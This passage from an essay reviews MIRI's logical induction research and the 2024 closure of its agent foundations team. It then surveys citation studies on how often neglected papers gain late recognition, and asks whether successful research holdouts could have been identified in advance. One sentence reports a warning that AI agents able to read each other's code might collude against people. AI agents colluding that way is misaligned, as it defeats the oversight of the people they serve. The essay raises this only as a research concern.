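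The agenda's best-known result is logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. An AI needs something like this to reason about computer programs, including itself, because it may know a program's full code but not have time to run it.

Ordinary probability theory cannot describe that kind of uncertainty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use the 87,653rd digit of π as an example. Let φ be the statement that this digit is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, as it implies every other mathematical truth. The rules of probability require that

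Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B

so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ, without having calculated a single digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace this requirement with a weaker one, which they describe as a stock market:

1. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
2. The price of the share on day n is the reasoner's probability for the statement on that day.
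3. A separate program slowly publishes proofs.
4. Traders, which are also programs, look at the prices and buy or sell.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. "Possible" here means consistent with the proofs published so far. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit the market. An efficient trader runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

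This one condition has many consequences, and you can prove each of them by describing a trader who would get rich if it failed. Suppose that φ has a proof, but its price always stays at least ε below $1 after day s. A trader who buys one share a day from then on will have gained at least

ε(n − s)

by day n, once the proof is out. That has no limit, so the price of a provable statement must approach $1.

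One example is the series of statements "the nth digit of π is a 7" for larger and larger n, assuming that no efficient program can predict those digits. If the price keeps falling at least ε below 10 cents, a trader can keep buying, as long as it limits its losses by waiting for old bets to resolve before making new ones. About a tenth of the shares will pay out, for an average profit of at least ε per share. The price therefore has to settle at about 10 cents, which is also what a sensible person would guess.

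A third trader prevents unjustified certainty. Suppose that nobody can ever disprove ψ, but its price falls toward zero. The trader buys one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents and so on. It spends no more than

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1

and ends up with an unlimited number of shares. Since ψ might be true, the possible gain is unlimited, so the price cannot go to zero.

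The prices also reflect patterns before the proofs arrive. MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2016), gives the example of a brilliant mathematician whose conjectures are hard to prove but keep turning out to be true. If an efficient program can list the conjectures, the prices of new ones will rise toward $1 well before anyone can check them. A trader can also help correct prices without knowing what a statement is about. If "this program outputs 3" costs 60 cents and "this program outputs 4" costs 70 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.30 and will owe at most $1, because the two statements can't both be true.

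Statements about the market itself seem harder to price. Let χ be the statement "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and traders should buy; otherwise, χ is false and they should sell. If traders can switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change, which guarantees that a stable set of prices exists. The price of χ ends up extremely close to 50 cents, and no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below.

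A computer can find such prices. Roughly, on day n the algorithm takes the first n traders on a list of all efficient ones, caps their losses and combines them into a single large trader. It then finds prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Over all days, those gains add up to at most $1. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the combined trader would too, so no trader can.

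### What logical induction left unsolved

Garrabrant and colleagues call their work "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm is far too slow to use, and no program can compute, in general, how long the prices will take to become good. The guarantees concern only the long run, so the prices could be bad for the first trillion days.

A more serious gap for alignment is that logical induction doesn't make decisions. Suppose a program chooses between actions A and B by predicting what would happen after each. The program always does the same thing in the same situation, so if it is going to choose A, "the program chooses B" is logically false. Anything follows from a false statement, including that B would make everyone rich and that B would kill everyone. A good agent needs sensible predictions even for actions it won't take. A logical inductor, which is any reasoner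 that meets the criterion, probably has reasonable beliefs about what would happen after B until it can prove that it won't choose B. But Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee this, and the probability it assigns to B eventually falls to zero.

The algorithm also can't select which questions to work on, and someone who cares about one conjecture has no obvious way to make it concentrate on that one. It finds new theories by brute force, going through every efficient method of detecting a pattern, which doesn't help explain how a scientist comes up with a good theory.

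The result also has very little to do with what goals an AI should have. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent with the simple goal of making diamond, defined as a particular arrangement of carbon atoms. If the agent's best model of the world does not contain atoms, someone has to say what in that model counts as diamond. Better probabilities for theorems do not solve this problem, which was a separate item on the agenda.

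MIRI hoped logical induction would have indirect benefits. For example, an AI that learns what people want by watching them should not conclude that someone who makes a losing chess move wanted to lose. Logical induction offers a model of a person who knows the rules but has not worked out all the consequences. Garrabrant and colleagues also compare their algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can carry out. They point out that its basic idea, to consult many experts and reward the accurate ones, is now common in practical statistics. That is true, but researchers developed several of the successful methods independently of Solomonoff's theory, so it is weak evidence that impractical theories of this kind usually lead to useful tools.

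### The assessments of 2020 and 2024

In July 2016, shortly before the logical induction paper came out, MIRI announced that it would spend about half its research time on a second agenda, aligning learning systems. In 2017 it began another, mostly secret programme, which became its largest. The aim was to find a foundation for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks.

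In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret programme had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He was not sure whether the cause was their own execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He also considered progress too slow for a field "working under a deadline". MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year on all its activities.

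Agent foundations research was mostly public and separate from the work that MIRI said had "largely failed". In the same update, MIRI chose two public pieces of agent foundations work as its most interesting of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. The other was infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel for reasoners whose list of hypotheses may not include the truth.

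Even after MIRI's research failed, its research leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most alignment proposals they had seen, and they expected their next ideas to differ from the popular ones too.

MIRI made its next big change in a January 2024 strategy update. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI would keep supporting some technical research, but its top priority was now "broad public communication and policy change". It had become "increasingly pessimistic" that anyone would solve alignment "in time", and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AI with general human-level abilities was nine years away.

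MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the end of the agent foundations team. Garrabrant and the others would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had lost confidence in this type of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". Managers had considered refocusing the team or keeping it as a separately funded group, but decided against both. They also praised the team for "some stellar work over the years".

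Abram Demski, a member of the team, was blunter in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), where he writes that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He also thought secrecy had held research back, because secret work gets less feedback. There had always been an idea at MIRI that "something would happen" if researchers made a big enough discovery, but he never knew what.

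Demski did not think the research itself was a mistake. He planned to keep studying when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve the properties that make it safe, and when one intelligence can justifiably trust another. He set up a page where readers could pay him directly, though he did not expect it to become his main income.

### Wrong, too slow or undecided

One reader of the June newsletter asked why MIRI would stop funding slow research while campaigning for a long halt to AI development, which would give that research time to finish. A member of MIRI's staff replied that its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular", but added that the world was better off with the work than without it. So the published reason, lack of time, probably wasn't the only one.

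A research programme described as "too slow" also wouldn't necessarily succeed with more time. It may be slow because its subject is hard or because what its researchers are looking for doesn't exist, and the two can look the same for a long time. Soares acknowledged this about the secret programme in 2020. In its statement about the agent foundations team, MIRI didn't say which explanation applied.

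The case against MIRI's work is that its theorems, though they have held up, describe the wrong kind of thing. Today's most capable AI systems are large trained networks that nobody designed from a theory of ideal reasoning, and it is hard to find a case where such a theory helped someone discover or fix a fault in one. Some people who still favour mathematical work on alignment expect little from MIRI's version and prefer newer theories about how trained systems form concepts.

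All this makes the theory look less useful than MIRI hoped, but it does not refute MIRI's premise that companies would need a theory to make powerful AI safe. MIRI never said they would need one to build it. Nobody has yet had to align a system far beyond human ability, so the premise remains untested. If developers manage it by testing and correction, MIRI was wrong. If they try and fail, MIRI will have been right that testing was not enough, although that would not show that its own mathematics would have helped.

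The verdict "right but too slow" depends on who does the mathematics. Another reader of the newsletter had drafted an open letter against dropping the team, arguing that this research should be ready for a period when AI could speed it up, but later decided that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. AI systems now take part in mathematical discovery, so the pace of a few people in 2024 may be a poor guide to future progress. But MIRI had chosen problems that it thought people could not safely hand over to AI. Even if an AI can prove a theorem about trust between agents, someone still has to judge whether the theorem uses the right definition of trust.

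Some mathematicians outside MIRI treat its results as a useful start. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites colleagues to work on alignment and presents logical induction as a way for an agent to estimate what an unfamiliar program will do. Levine gives even more space to an earlier theorem by six researchers, including Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI. The theorem is about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Here the players are programs that can read each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

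Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though they might seem likely to wait for each other forever. Let φ be the statement that both cooperate. If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so φ will be true. Formal arithmetic can prove this. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any system that can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" can also prove φ. So a proof of φ exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

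Levine thinks this could matter as AI agents begin to do business with one another, but warns that the same openness might help them collude against people. Researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation in the proof language Lean. Levine lists the length of the proofs needed for realistic programs as an open problem.

People who worked in MIRI's tradition have also continued to publish. Kosoy's 75-page paper on imprecise bandits appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. In Kosoy's version, some uncertainty remains however long the player keeps trying. In November 2025 Demski published an explanation of condensation, a theory by his former MIRI colleague Sam Eisenstat about how a reasoner can organise information into concepts. Newer papers also cite the tradition's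 work. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites Kosoy's paper and two statements of her alignment agenda. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites logical induction and earlier MIRI papers.

Publication in a respected journal, a sympathetic survey and a few citations are good signs for the mathematics. They do not vindicate the research, because most alignment researchers have not accepted its main claim, that safety requires a theory of this kind first. That claim is still best judged undecided, which is disappointing after eleven years of research that was meant to be ready before powerful AI arrived.

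### Stopping where Cyc went on

MIRI's leaders stopped paying for agent foundations when they lost hope in it, whereas Lenat kept Cyc going through decades of missed forecasts. Cycorp had paying customers, but MIRI relied on donations and believed that time was running out, so time spent on one plan left less for others. MIRI had also changed its basic purpose before, which probably made it easier to do so again. Its willingness to change is to its credit, but the decision rested mainly on the judgement of two people. Outsiders had even less to check that judgement against than they had with Cyc, because Lenat had set public targets and MIRI had none for agent foundations that the team could be seen to miss. Closing Cycorp would probably have ended work on Cyc, but MIRI's researchers were free to continue after their team closed, since they needed little equipment and could try to raise money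 elsewhere.

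## How often neglected work is recognised late

Neural networks, Cyc, cold fusion and agent foundations are all well known, so they cannot be used to estimate a base rate. That requires counting the successes in a whole group chosen before anyone knows how its members will turn out. Nobody seems to have done this for holdouts. The closest substitute is research on delayed recognition, in which a paper has few citations for years and then gains many. Citation databases let researchers take all the papers published in one year and track how often each was later cited.

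When the Dutch citation researcher Anthony van Raan evaluated research groups, scientists sometimes told him that nobody had noticed a paper yet because it was ahead of its time. In *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004), he calls this the "Mendel syndrome", after Gregor Mendel, whose work on plant heredity went unrecognised for 34 years. Hearing this explanation gave van Raan a practical reason to want a count of how often papers are recognised late.

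### The papers of 1980

*Better Late Than Never?* (Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, 2003) followed about 450,000 papers from the 1980 volume of the Science Citation Index through 2000. A paper counted as rarely cited if it had at most one citation in its first three years or, on a stricter test, at most two in its first five. It counted as highly cited later if it reached at least 50 citations and ten times the average for its journal.

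Sixty papers passed with the three-year test, or 1.3 in every 10,000. Only 16 passed with the five-year test, or about 0.4 in 10,000.

These are shares of all papers, including the many that did well from the start. For someone whose work is being ignored, the chance for a paper that starts badly is more relevant. About 40% of the papers, or 180,000, had no citations after three years. Even if all 60 late successes came from that group, only 1 in 3,000 papers in it became highly cited. Roughly 140,000 papers still had no citations after five years, and at most about 1 in 9,000 of those became highly cited. Few of these papers succeeded even by a much lower standard. By 2000, 0.3% of them had more than 15 citations, compared with 25% of all papers, and about 70% still had none.

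Glänzel and colleagues also examined 15 of the late successes closely. Some were convincing, such as a paper that introduced fractional Fourier transforms, a mathematical tool, and had no citations from other researchers until 1988. Others were less convincing. A German medical paper had no citations by the end of 1982 but 19 by the end of 1984, which is not a long wait, and it had no citations in the database after 1991. A statistics paper had seemed neglected only because the index covered natural science journals, while social scientists had been citing it often since 1981.

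Most of the authors had written other papers that attracted citations promptly, so somebody judging these researchers by all their work would not have overlooked them.

*The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (Glänzel and Garfield, 2004), a short version of their research for a magazine, concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. This fairly summarises the data if "significant" means highly cited within about twenty years. That definition excludes any correct idea that nobody took up in that time.

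### A continuous scale of delay

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) objected in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* that earlier counts depended on arbitrary thresholds. They developed a score that works for any paper, the beauty coefficient, and calculated it for 22,379,244 papers from more than a century of research.

To see how it works, draw a graph of a paper's yearly citations from its publication to its best year, and then a straight line between those two points. A paper that sleeps for a long time and then takes off has a curve that sags far below the line. The coefficient adds up the gaps, year by year. Let cₜ be the number of citations the paper gets at age t, and let m be its age in its best year. The height of the line at age t is

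ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀)t/m

and the beauty coefficient is

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = m

Dividing makes a gap count for less in a year when the paper already had several citations. If the paper had none, the formula divides by 1.

Suppose that a paper has no citations for ten years, at ages 0 to 9, and then gets ten in the year it reaches age ten, which turns out to be its best. The line rises from 0 to 10 in ten years, so its height at age t is simply t. The gaps are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and at age ten the curve meets the line. Therefore

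B = 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45

A paper whose citations rise steadily from the beginning has a B of zero, and one that gains most of its citations early can have a negative score. At the other extreme, a 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how substances in solution stick to surfaces scores 11,600. Its citations began to rise sharply in about 2002, partly because it was useful for new methods of purifying water.

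Papers with delayed recognition are usually called sleeping beauties. Ke and colleagues scored papers for delayed recognition and found that most score low and a few extremely high, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. They concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional.

This sounds like a flat contradiction of the earlier study, but the two results are compatible. The top 1% of papers begins at a B of 33.21, so the example paper, with a score of 45, is comfortably in it. Yet it may never get another citation, and Glänzel and colleagues required at least 50. More generally, a paper with no citations until age m, and then p citations in its best year, scores

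B = p(m − 1)/2

Five citations at age 15 give a score of 35, so a paper with only five citations in total can be in the top 1%. Delay of that kind is common, but Glänzel and colleagues counted only delay followed by great influence, which is rare.

A continuous scale also gives no rate until someone chooses a cut-off. Aghayeva, in *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, writes that the 2015 results raise the estimated share of sleeping beauties at least a hundredfold, from van Raan's 0.01%. This apparently counts the top 1% of papers as sleeping beauties, which would give a share of 1% whatever the data. Counting only the 1,000 highest-scoring papers would give a share of about 0.4 in 10,000, close to the five-year test's result for papers from 1980. Both shares would be smaller if Ke and colleagues had not left out almost 13 million papers with no citations.

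Each of the fifteen highest-scoring papers was recognised only after at least 46 years, so the earlier method, which stopped after 21 years, would have missed them all.

### Longer sleep, smaller chance

Van Raan's 2004 count covered about 20 million articles. He found that the number of sleeping beauties falls steeply as the sleep gets longer, roughly in proportion to

s^(−2.7)

where s is the length of the sleep in years. Doubling it divides the number by about 6.5. Of about a million articles from 1988, only 48 had at most ten citations in their first ten years and then more than twenty in the next four.

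Fewer papers sleep for ten years than for five, so the falling number does not by itself show that each paper's chance of waking gets worse. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) counts both the papers that slept and those that woke. The table shows its results for physics, where a paper woke if it averaged at least five citations a year over the ten years after its sleep.

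| Average citations a year during the sleep | Woke after five years | Woke after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71 of 653,483 (1 in 9,200) | 3 of 330,189 (1 in 110,000) |
| At most 0.5 | 453 of 1,181,271 (1 in 2,600) | 125 of 845,821 (1 in 6,800) |
| At most 1 | 1,801 of 1,522,091 (1 in 850) | 389 of 1,035,533 (1 in 2,700) |

Each row includes the papers in the rows above it. In every row, the chance of late recognition falls as the sleep gets longer. It falls most for uncited papers, although their three successes are too few to give a precise rate. Papers with at most one citation a year for ten years had a 1 in 4,400 chance in chemistry and a 1 in 3,100 chance in engineering and computer science.

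Papers that go uncited for their first ten years rarely become highly cited later. In *On the Citation Lifecycle of Papers with Delayed Recognition*, Lachance and Larivière followed 127,284 papers published from 1963 to 1975 that were first cited only after ten full years. By 37 years after publication, more than half had never been cited again, and 92.6% had five or fewer citations. Only 82 (0.06%) had more than 50, compared with 11.3% of other papers from the same years. These figures overstate how often neglected work is recognised, because the sample excludes papers that were never cited.

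### Newer counts, and what chance can do

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas*. They applied the beauty coefficient to 733,648 physics papers and counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that are rarely cited together. Of the papers with the longest delays, 59% were novel, compared with 38% of those that succeeded at once. They also report that 33% of highly cited papers had a significant delay.

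The second figure is the share of successes that came late. A holdout might easily misread it, because the share of neglected papers that succeed could still be one in several thousand. The measure also favours highly cited papers. In the formula B = p(m − 1)/2, doubling the citations in the best year doubles the score, even if the wait is the same. Tao and colleagues conclude that "most high-impact research faces delayed recognition", but 33% is not a majority. Their result on novelty is more useful, since it suggests that unusual work tends to wait longer for recognition. But moderately novel papers were more likely to have a high impact than the most radical ones.

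*Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) still cites the older estimate that 0.01% of papers are sleeping beauties, and argues that papers without many early citations are unlikely to become highly influential.

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, first used the term "delayed recognition" in a 1980 paper. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, found that other people cited that paper only ten times in 25 years. Garfield kept writing about the subject into the 1990s, then in 2004 co-wrote the article that called delayed recognition a myth. That same year van Raan revived the idea under the name "sleeping beauties", and in 2007 Garfield's paper began to attract a modest number of citations. It counts as a sleeping beauty under van Raan's rules, which ignore self-citations, but not under Garfield's own, because he had cited it too often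 himself.

Some awakenings may also be luck. In *A mathematical theory of citing*, a simulation of scientists who cite at random produces both the citation history of an ordinary paper and one that looks like that of an important discovery made too early. Burrell (2005) also argues, in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, that an awakening could be chance. Chance probably doesn't explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues shuffled the real citations among physics papers, keeping them in order of time, no paper scored much above 30, whereas one paper from 1951 scored 1,722 with its real citations. Still, because chance may produce some awakenings, a late rise in citations doesn't prove that a paper was better than people had thought.

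### Following projects instead of papers

A claim or project that researchers followed to its outcome would be a closer match for a holdout. In a small example from medicine, *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes 101 articles, published in six leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983, that clearly promised an important new treatment or way of preventing disease.

| Outcome | Number of the 101 |
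|---|---|
| Tested in a randomised trial by 2003 | 27 |
| At least one trial with a positive result | 19 |
| In licensed use when the researchers checked | 5 |
| In wide use | 1 |

About 5% of the 101 articles therefore led to licensed treatments. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. *Identifying and understanding factors that affect the translation of therapies* gives a similar range of 5–10% from earlier studies of the most promising laboratory work. For the successes, the median wait from the basic discovery to the first highly cited human study was 24 years, according to *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*.

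These were fashionable claims in the best journals, and unfashionable ones probably don't reach patients more often. But it is much harder for a claim to lead to a licensed treatment than to be right, because a true finding can still lead to a drug that is too toxic or that no company wants to make.

*Beyond the Grave* (2026) classes 12,570 scientific software projects as abandoned because they had gone six months without a change. Of these, 2,984, or 24%, later showed some activity. The figure mostly suggests that six months is too soon to give up on a project. The activity may be as minor as a corrected typing error, and renewed work on a program doesn't necessarily mean its ideas were right.

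*The zbMATH Open Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes a database that covers centuries of mathematics and could help trace ideas that faded and later returned. Its example compares the output of two whole subjects, probability and logic, by decade, and it doesn't give the rate at which faded ideas return. No comparable count seems to exist for rejected theories or long research programmes.

### Why a neglected paper is not a holdout

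Holdouts often get plenty of attention. *Challenging dominant physics paradigms* describes people who question accepted theories as having trouble getting grants and publishing in mainstream journals, which is a different problem from publishing work that nobody reads. Critics usually have to cite a claim to refute it, so cold fusion always had plenty of citations. So did some of the famous successes, such as neural networks in the late 1980s and Marshall and Warren's work on ulcers. A search for sleeping beauties would probably miss both.

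The papers it does find had seldom met opposition. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide, which chemists needed in quantity once graphene became popular, has one of the highest scores. So does a 1927 method for estimating a proportion. About 80% of the top 1,000 papers got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. In many of these cases, another field had found a use for a paper that its own field had never rejected. The authors were not especially marginal either. MIT and Cambridge top van Raan's list of institutions that produced sleeping beauties in physics.

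Citations also do not show that a paper is correct. Ke and colleagues' top fifteen includes the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. It became very influential, but experiments have since ruled out the kind of completion the three physicists had in mind. Van Raan's most extreme case in 2004 was a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that would combine gravity with the other forces. String theorists took up the paper nine years later, but there is still no experimental evidence for supergravity. Neither paper has been vindicated, if vindication means later acceptance on evidence.

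Then there is the problem of turning a rate for papers into a rate for research programmes, which may publish hundreds. Suppose that a programme has 200 papers and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of late recognition. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one paper succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

If all 200 papers always succeed or fail together, the chance is 0.01%. The true chance is somewhere in between, because papers on the same topic tend to wake at about the same time. Van Raan remarks that the whole field of supergravity was in a sense asleep when Romans published. So the same data are consistent with rates that differ by a factor of 200, and even the higher rate is only the chance that a single paper becomes popular. One of Cyc's papers could become popular in 2040 even if Cyc's main claim is wrong.

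### Correct ideas that nobody came back to

All these counts include a good idea only if somebody eventually noticed it. In Scientific American's *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full*, the astronomer Avi Loeb compares vindicated scientists to an ant in the kitchen, because for every one you see there are probably many more that you don't. Otto Struve proposed in 1952 that astronomers look for large planets close to other stars, but they took about four decades to consider the search worth the telescope time. Loeb argues that people who cite such stories as proof that the truth wins in the end are also relying on a biased sample, since other good ideas must have been lost when the people who had them died.

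This is survivorship bias working in the opposite direction, since forgotten correct ideas make holdouts look right less often than they are. The effect could be large. Let b be the base rate of vindication, and let q be the share of the remaining holdouts who were right without anyone finding out. The share who were right is then

b + (1 − b)q

If 2% of holdouts are vindicated and 5% of the rest are correct but forgotten, then 6.9% are correct overall. Out of 1,000 holdouts, that would be 20 vindicated and 49 forgotten.

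Nobody knows what q is. Loeb, who leads a search for signs of alien technology and has some sympathy with outsiders, thinks many ideas must have been lost. Van Raan told Pesquisa FAPESP that most unnoticed articles will stay unnoticed "simply because they are not interesting". He is surely right about most of them, but even if he is right about 95%, q could be 5%.

Either view is hard to test, because we usually learn that a forgotten idea was correct only when someone else has it again. John Lykoudis, the Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics, would still be considered a crank if Marshall and Warren had not later linked ulcers to bacteria. Rediscovery also limits the harm done by neglect, since abandoning an idea once only delays it if several people are likely to reach it.

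### The range these data allow

There is good evidence on how often neglected papers are recognised late. Between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 later attract a substantial number of citations, depending on the field, how long the paper was neglected and how success is defined. Mendel's example is therefore a weak defence of an uncited paper.

There is no such range for holdouts. They differ in too many ways from people whose papers go uncited, and the medical figures of 1% to 5% concern popular claims and a demanding kind of success. A vindication rate of 2% would be consistent with everything counted so far, but so would 0.2% or 10%. Even 30% would not contradict the citation data, though those data don't support it either. The share of holdouts who are right, whether or not they are ever vindicated, is even more uncertain.

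Historians could narrow down the rate by choosing a year such as 1960, going through the review articles and conference proceedings of several fields, and listing every theory that most specialists had rejected but somebody still defended. They would then have to find out what happened to each theory, including the dull ones. The work would be slow and the judgements open to dispute, but a few hundred cases would be enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 10%.

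## Whether success could have been told from failure in advance

A low rate of vindication would matter much less if funders could recognise the successful holdouts early. The table compares the main cases on features that might have helped funders do so. "Small" costs are roughly the salaries and equipment of a few research groups.

| Case | Years held | Cost | Dated predictions met | Useful interim results | Open to outside tests | Main obstacle | How it ended |
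|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Late 1960s–2012, with a boom after 1986 | Total unknown | Few made | Reading digits, pronouncing text | Yes | World: processors and data. Idea: training, until 1986 | Vindicated |
| Continental drift | 1912–c. 1970 | Small | Few made | Explained ice-age deposits | Yes | World: instruments. Idea: the forces | Vindicated |
| Ulcer bacterium | 1982–1994 | Small | Few made | Found the bacterium in ulcer patients | Yes | World: trials take years | Vindicated |
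| mRNA medicine | c. 1990–2020 | Small until companies joined | Few made | Altered mRNA, 2005 | Yes | Idea: early versions did not work | Vindicated |
| Cyc | 1984 to now | About $200 million | Nearly all missed | Tools for searching records | Rarely | Idea | Main claim failed |
| Fifth Generation | 1982–1993 | About $417 million | Machines built, uses did not follow | Trained engineers | Partly | Both: rival chips, logic hard to run in parallel | Closed on schedule |
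| Steady-state cosmology | 1948–2001 | Small | Tests had no dates; most failed | Prompted better observations | Yes | Idea | Refuted |
| Cold fusion | 1989 to now | Tens of millions of dollars | None | Better measurements of deuterium in metals | Partly | Probably the idea | Not confirmed |
| Agent foundations at MIRI | 2013–2024 | Not published separately | None made | Logical induction | Theorems yes, main claim not yet | Unknown | Undecided |

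Most of the columns do little to distinguish success from failure in advance. Every project had useful interim results. Dated predictions would be a good test, but the successful holdouts made hardly any. Outsiders could test the work of all four successful holdouts, but they could also test steady-state cosmology, which allowed astronomers to refute it.

The obstacle column looks more promising, since the winners often seem to have needed something that later became available, but it is the hardest to fill in while a project is under way. Lenat thought Cyc needed more assertions, and cold fusion researchers thought they needed better palladium, while Karikó's reviewers saw fundamental problems with mRNA that turned out to have solutions.

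Defense Media Network describes self-driving vehicles from a 1985 DARPA programme whose neural networks were easily confused by leaves or muddy tyre tracks. It blames the hardware of the time. That explanation is natural now that neural networks can drive cars, but an engineer watching the vehicles in 1985 could just as reasonably have blamed the networks.

An obstacle in the world is more believable if supporters can name it in advance and say what would remove it. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should seem to shift slightly as the Earth goes round the sun. Nobody could see the shift, and his supporters had to suppose that the stars were too far away for it to be visible. Astronomers detected it with telescopes in 1838, almost three centuries after his book. The explanation was right, but a funder can't tell how long the wait will be even from a clear account of what is missing.

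### What a funder could have known in 1990

In 1990 both Cyc and neural networks had determined leaders and serious critics, and supporters of each said it would work much better when it was bigger. Both also had plenty of support. According to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, some neural network courses and doctoral programmes were turning students away. A consortium of large companies backed Cyc.

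A funder interested in neural networks could have read MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989). Over five months, its panels heard roughly 250 presentations and collected 77 applications, including a system that read Japanese characters and a robot forklift. The physicist Richard Feynman gave them three questions that they repeated throughout: what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other methods did the same job.

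Bernard Widrow, who directed the study, wrote that hype about neural networks "casts a dark shadow" over the solid work, and that the field still had to show it could solve important problems "in a unique and superior way". But Widrow had built neural networks himself, and many of the panellists were leading supporters. The DARPA official who commissioned the study said he personally expected neural networks to be the next major advance in computing. A cautious reader would have allowed for these sympathies, as with the logic programmers who evaluated the Fifth Generation.

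DARPA was more cautious with its money than its advisers. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* reports that the study recommended $400 million over eight years, or $50 million a year. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported a commitment of $33 million over 17 months, after which the Pentagon would review the results and decide whether to spend more. That is a little under half the recommended annual rate, or just over a quarter if, as Olazaran says, the programme lasted 28 months.

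Feynman's questions would have been harder to answer for Cyc. Its purpose was clear enough, but the evidence that it was working came mainly from its own team, and there was no common test for comparing it with other methods. Neural networks did have such tests, so an outsider could find out when another method did better. For example, DECtalk's hand-written rules still pronounced English better than NETtalk.

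Cyc also depended much more on people. In a 1990 article, Lenat and colleagues put the size of the knowledge base they wanted at around 100 million axioms. At the 80 minutes that a rule took in Cyc's early years, writing them all by hand would need

100,000,000 × 80 minutes ≈ 133 million hours

or about 67,000 person-years. The plan could therefore succeed only if Cyc learned to do most of the work itself, and five years in, a funder could have asked to see the time per assertion falling for that reason. Neural networks were short of computing power, which had been getting cheaper for decades. A funder in 1990 knew that chips would improve and that the wages of people who write logic would not fall.

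This was a real advantage, but nobody knew how large the shortfall in computing was. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold shortfall takes about 20 years to disappear and a millionfold one about 40. The DARPA study estimated that the human cortex makes about 10¹⁶ connections a second and called this clearly beyond anything that could be modelled. Training might also get stuck or take impossibly long on larger problems, as Minsky and Papert had objected, and more computing power would not necessarily have fixed that.

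Other differences are visible only with hindsight. In 1990 nobody could have counted on video games to fund the right processors, or on the web to supply millions of photographs and a vast amount of text. There was also little reason to think that a network could pick up common sense by predicting the next word. A sensible funder in 1990 could have preferred neural networks because they were easier to test and relied on computing power, which was getting cheaper, but could not have known that they would win, let alone that it would take until 2012.

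The choice should have been easier ten years later, because the evidence had moved towards neural networks even as they went out of fashion. Banks were using them to read cheques, while Cyc had missed its target date for learning to read.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a general test for cases like these. He thought scientists were often right to keep a theory that conflicts with some observations, so instead of judging single theories he judged research programmes, which are series of theories that share a core idea. Scientists working in a programme protect the core and change the assumptions around it. When a planet strays from its expected orbit, for example, a follower of Newton looks for another planet before giving up the law of gravity.

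As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, a programme is progressive if it meets two conditions:

1. Each new version predicts facts that earlier versions, rival programmes and conventional wisdom did not lead anyone to expect.
2. Some of those predictions turn out to be true.

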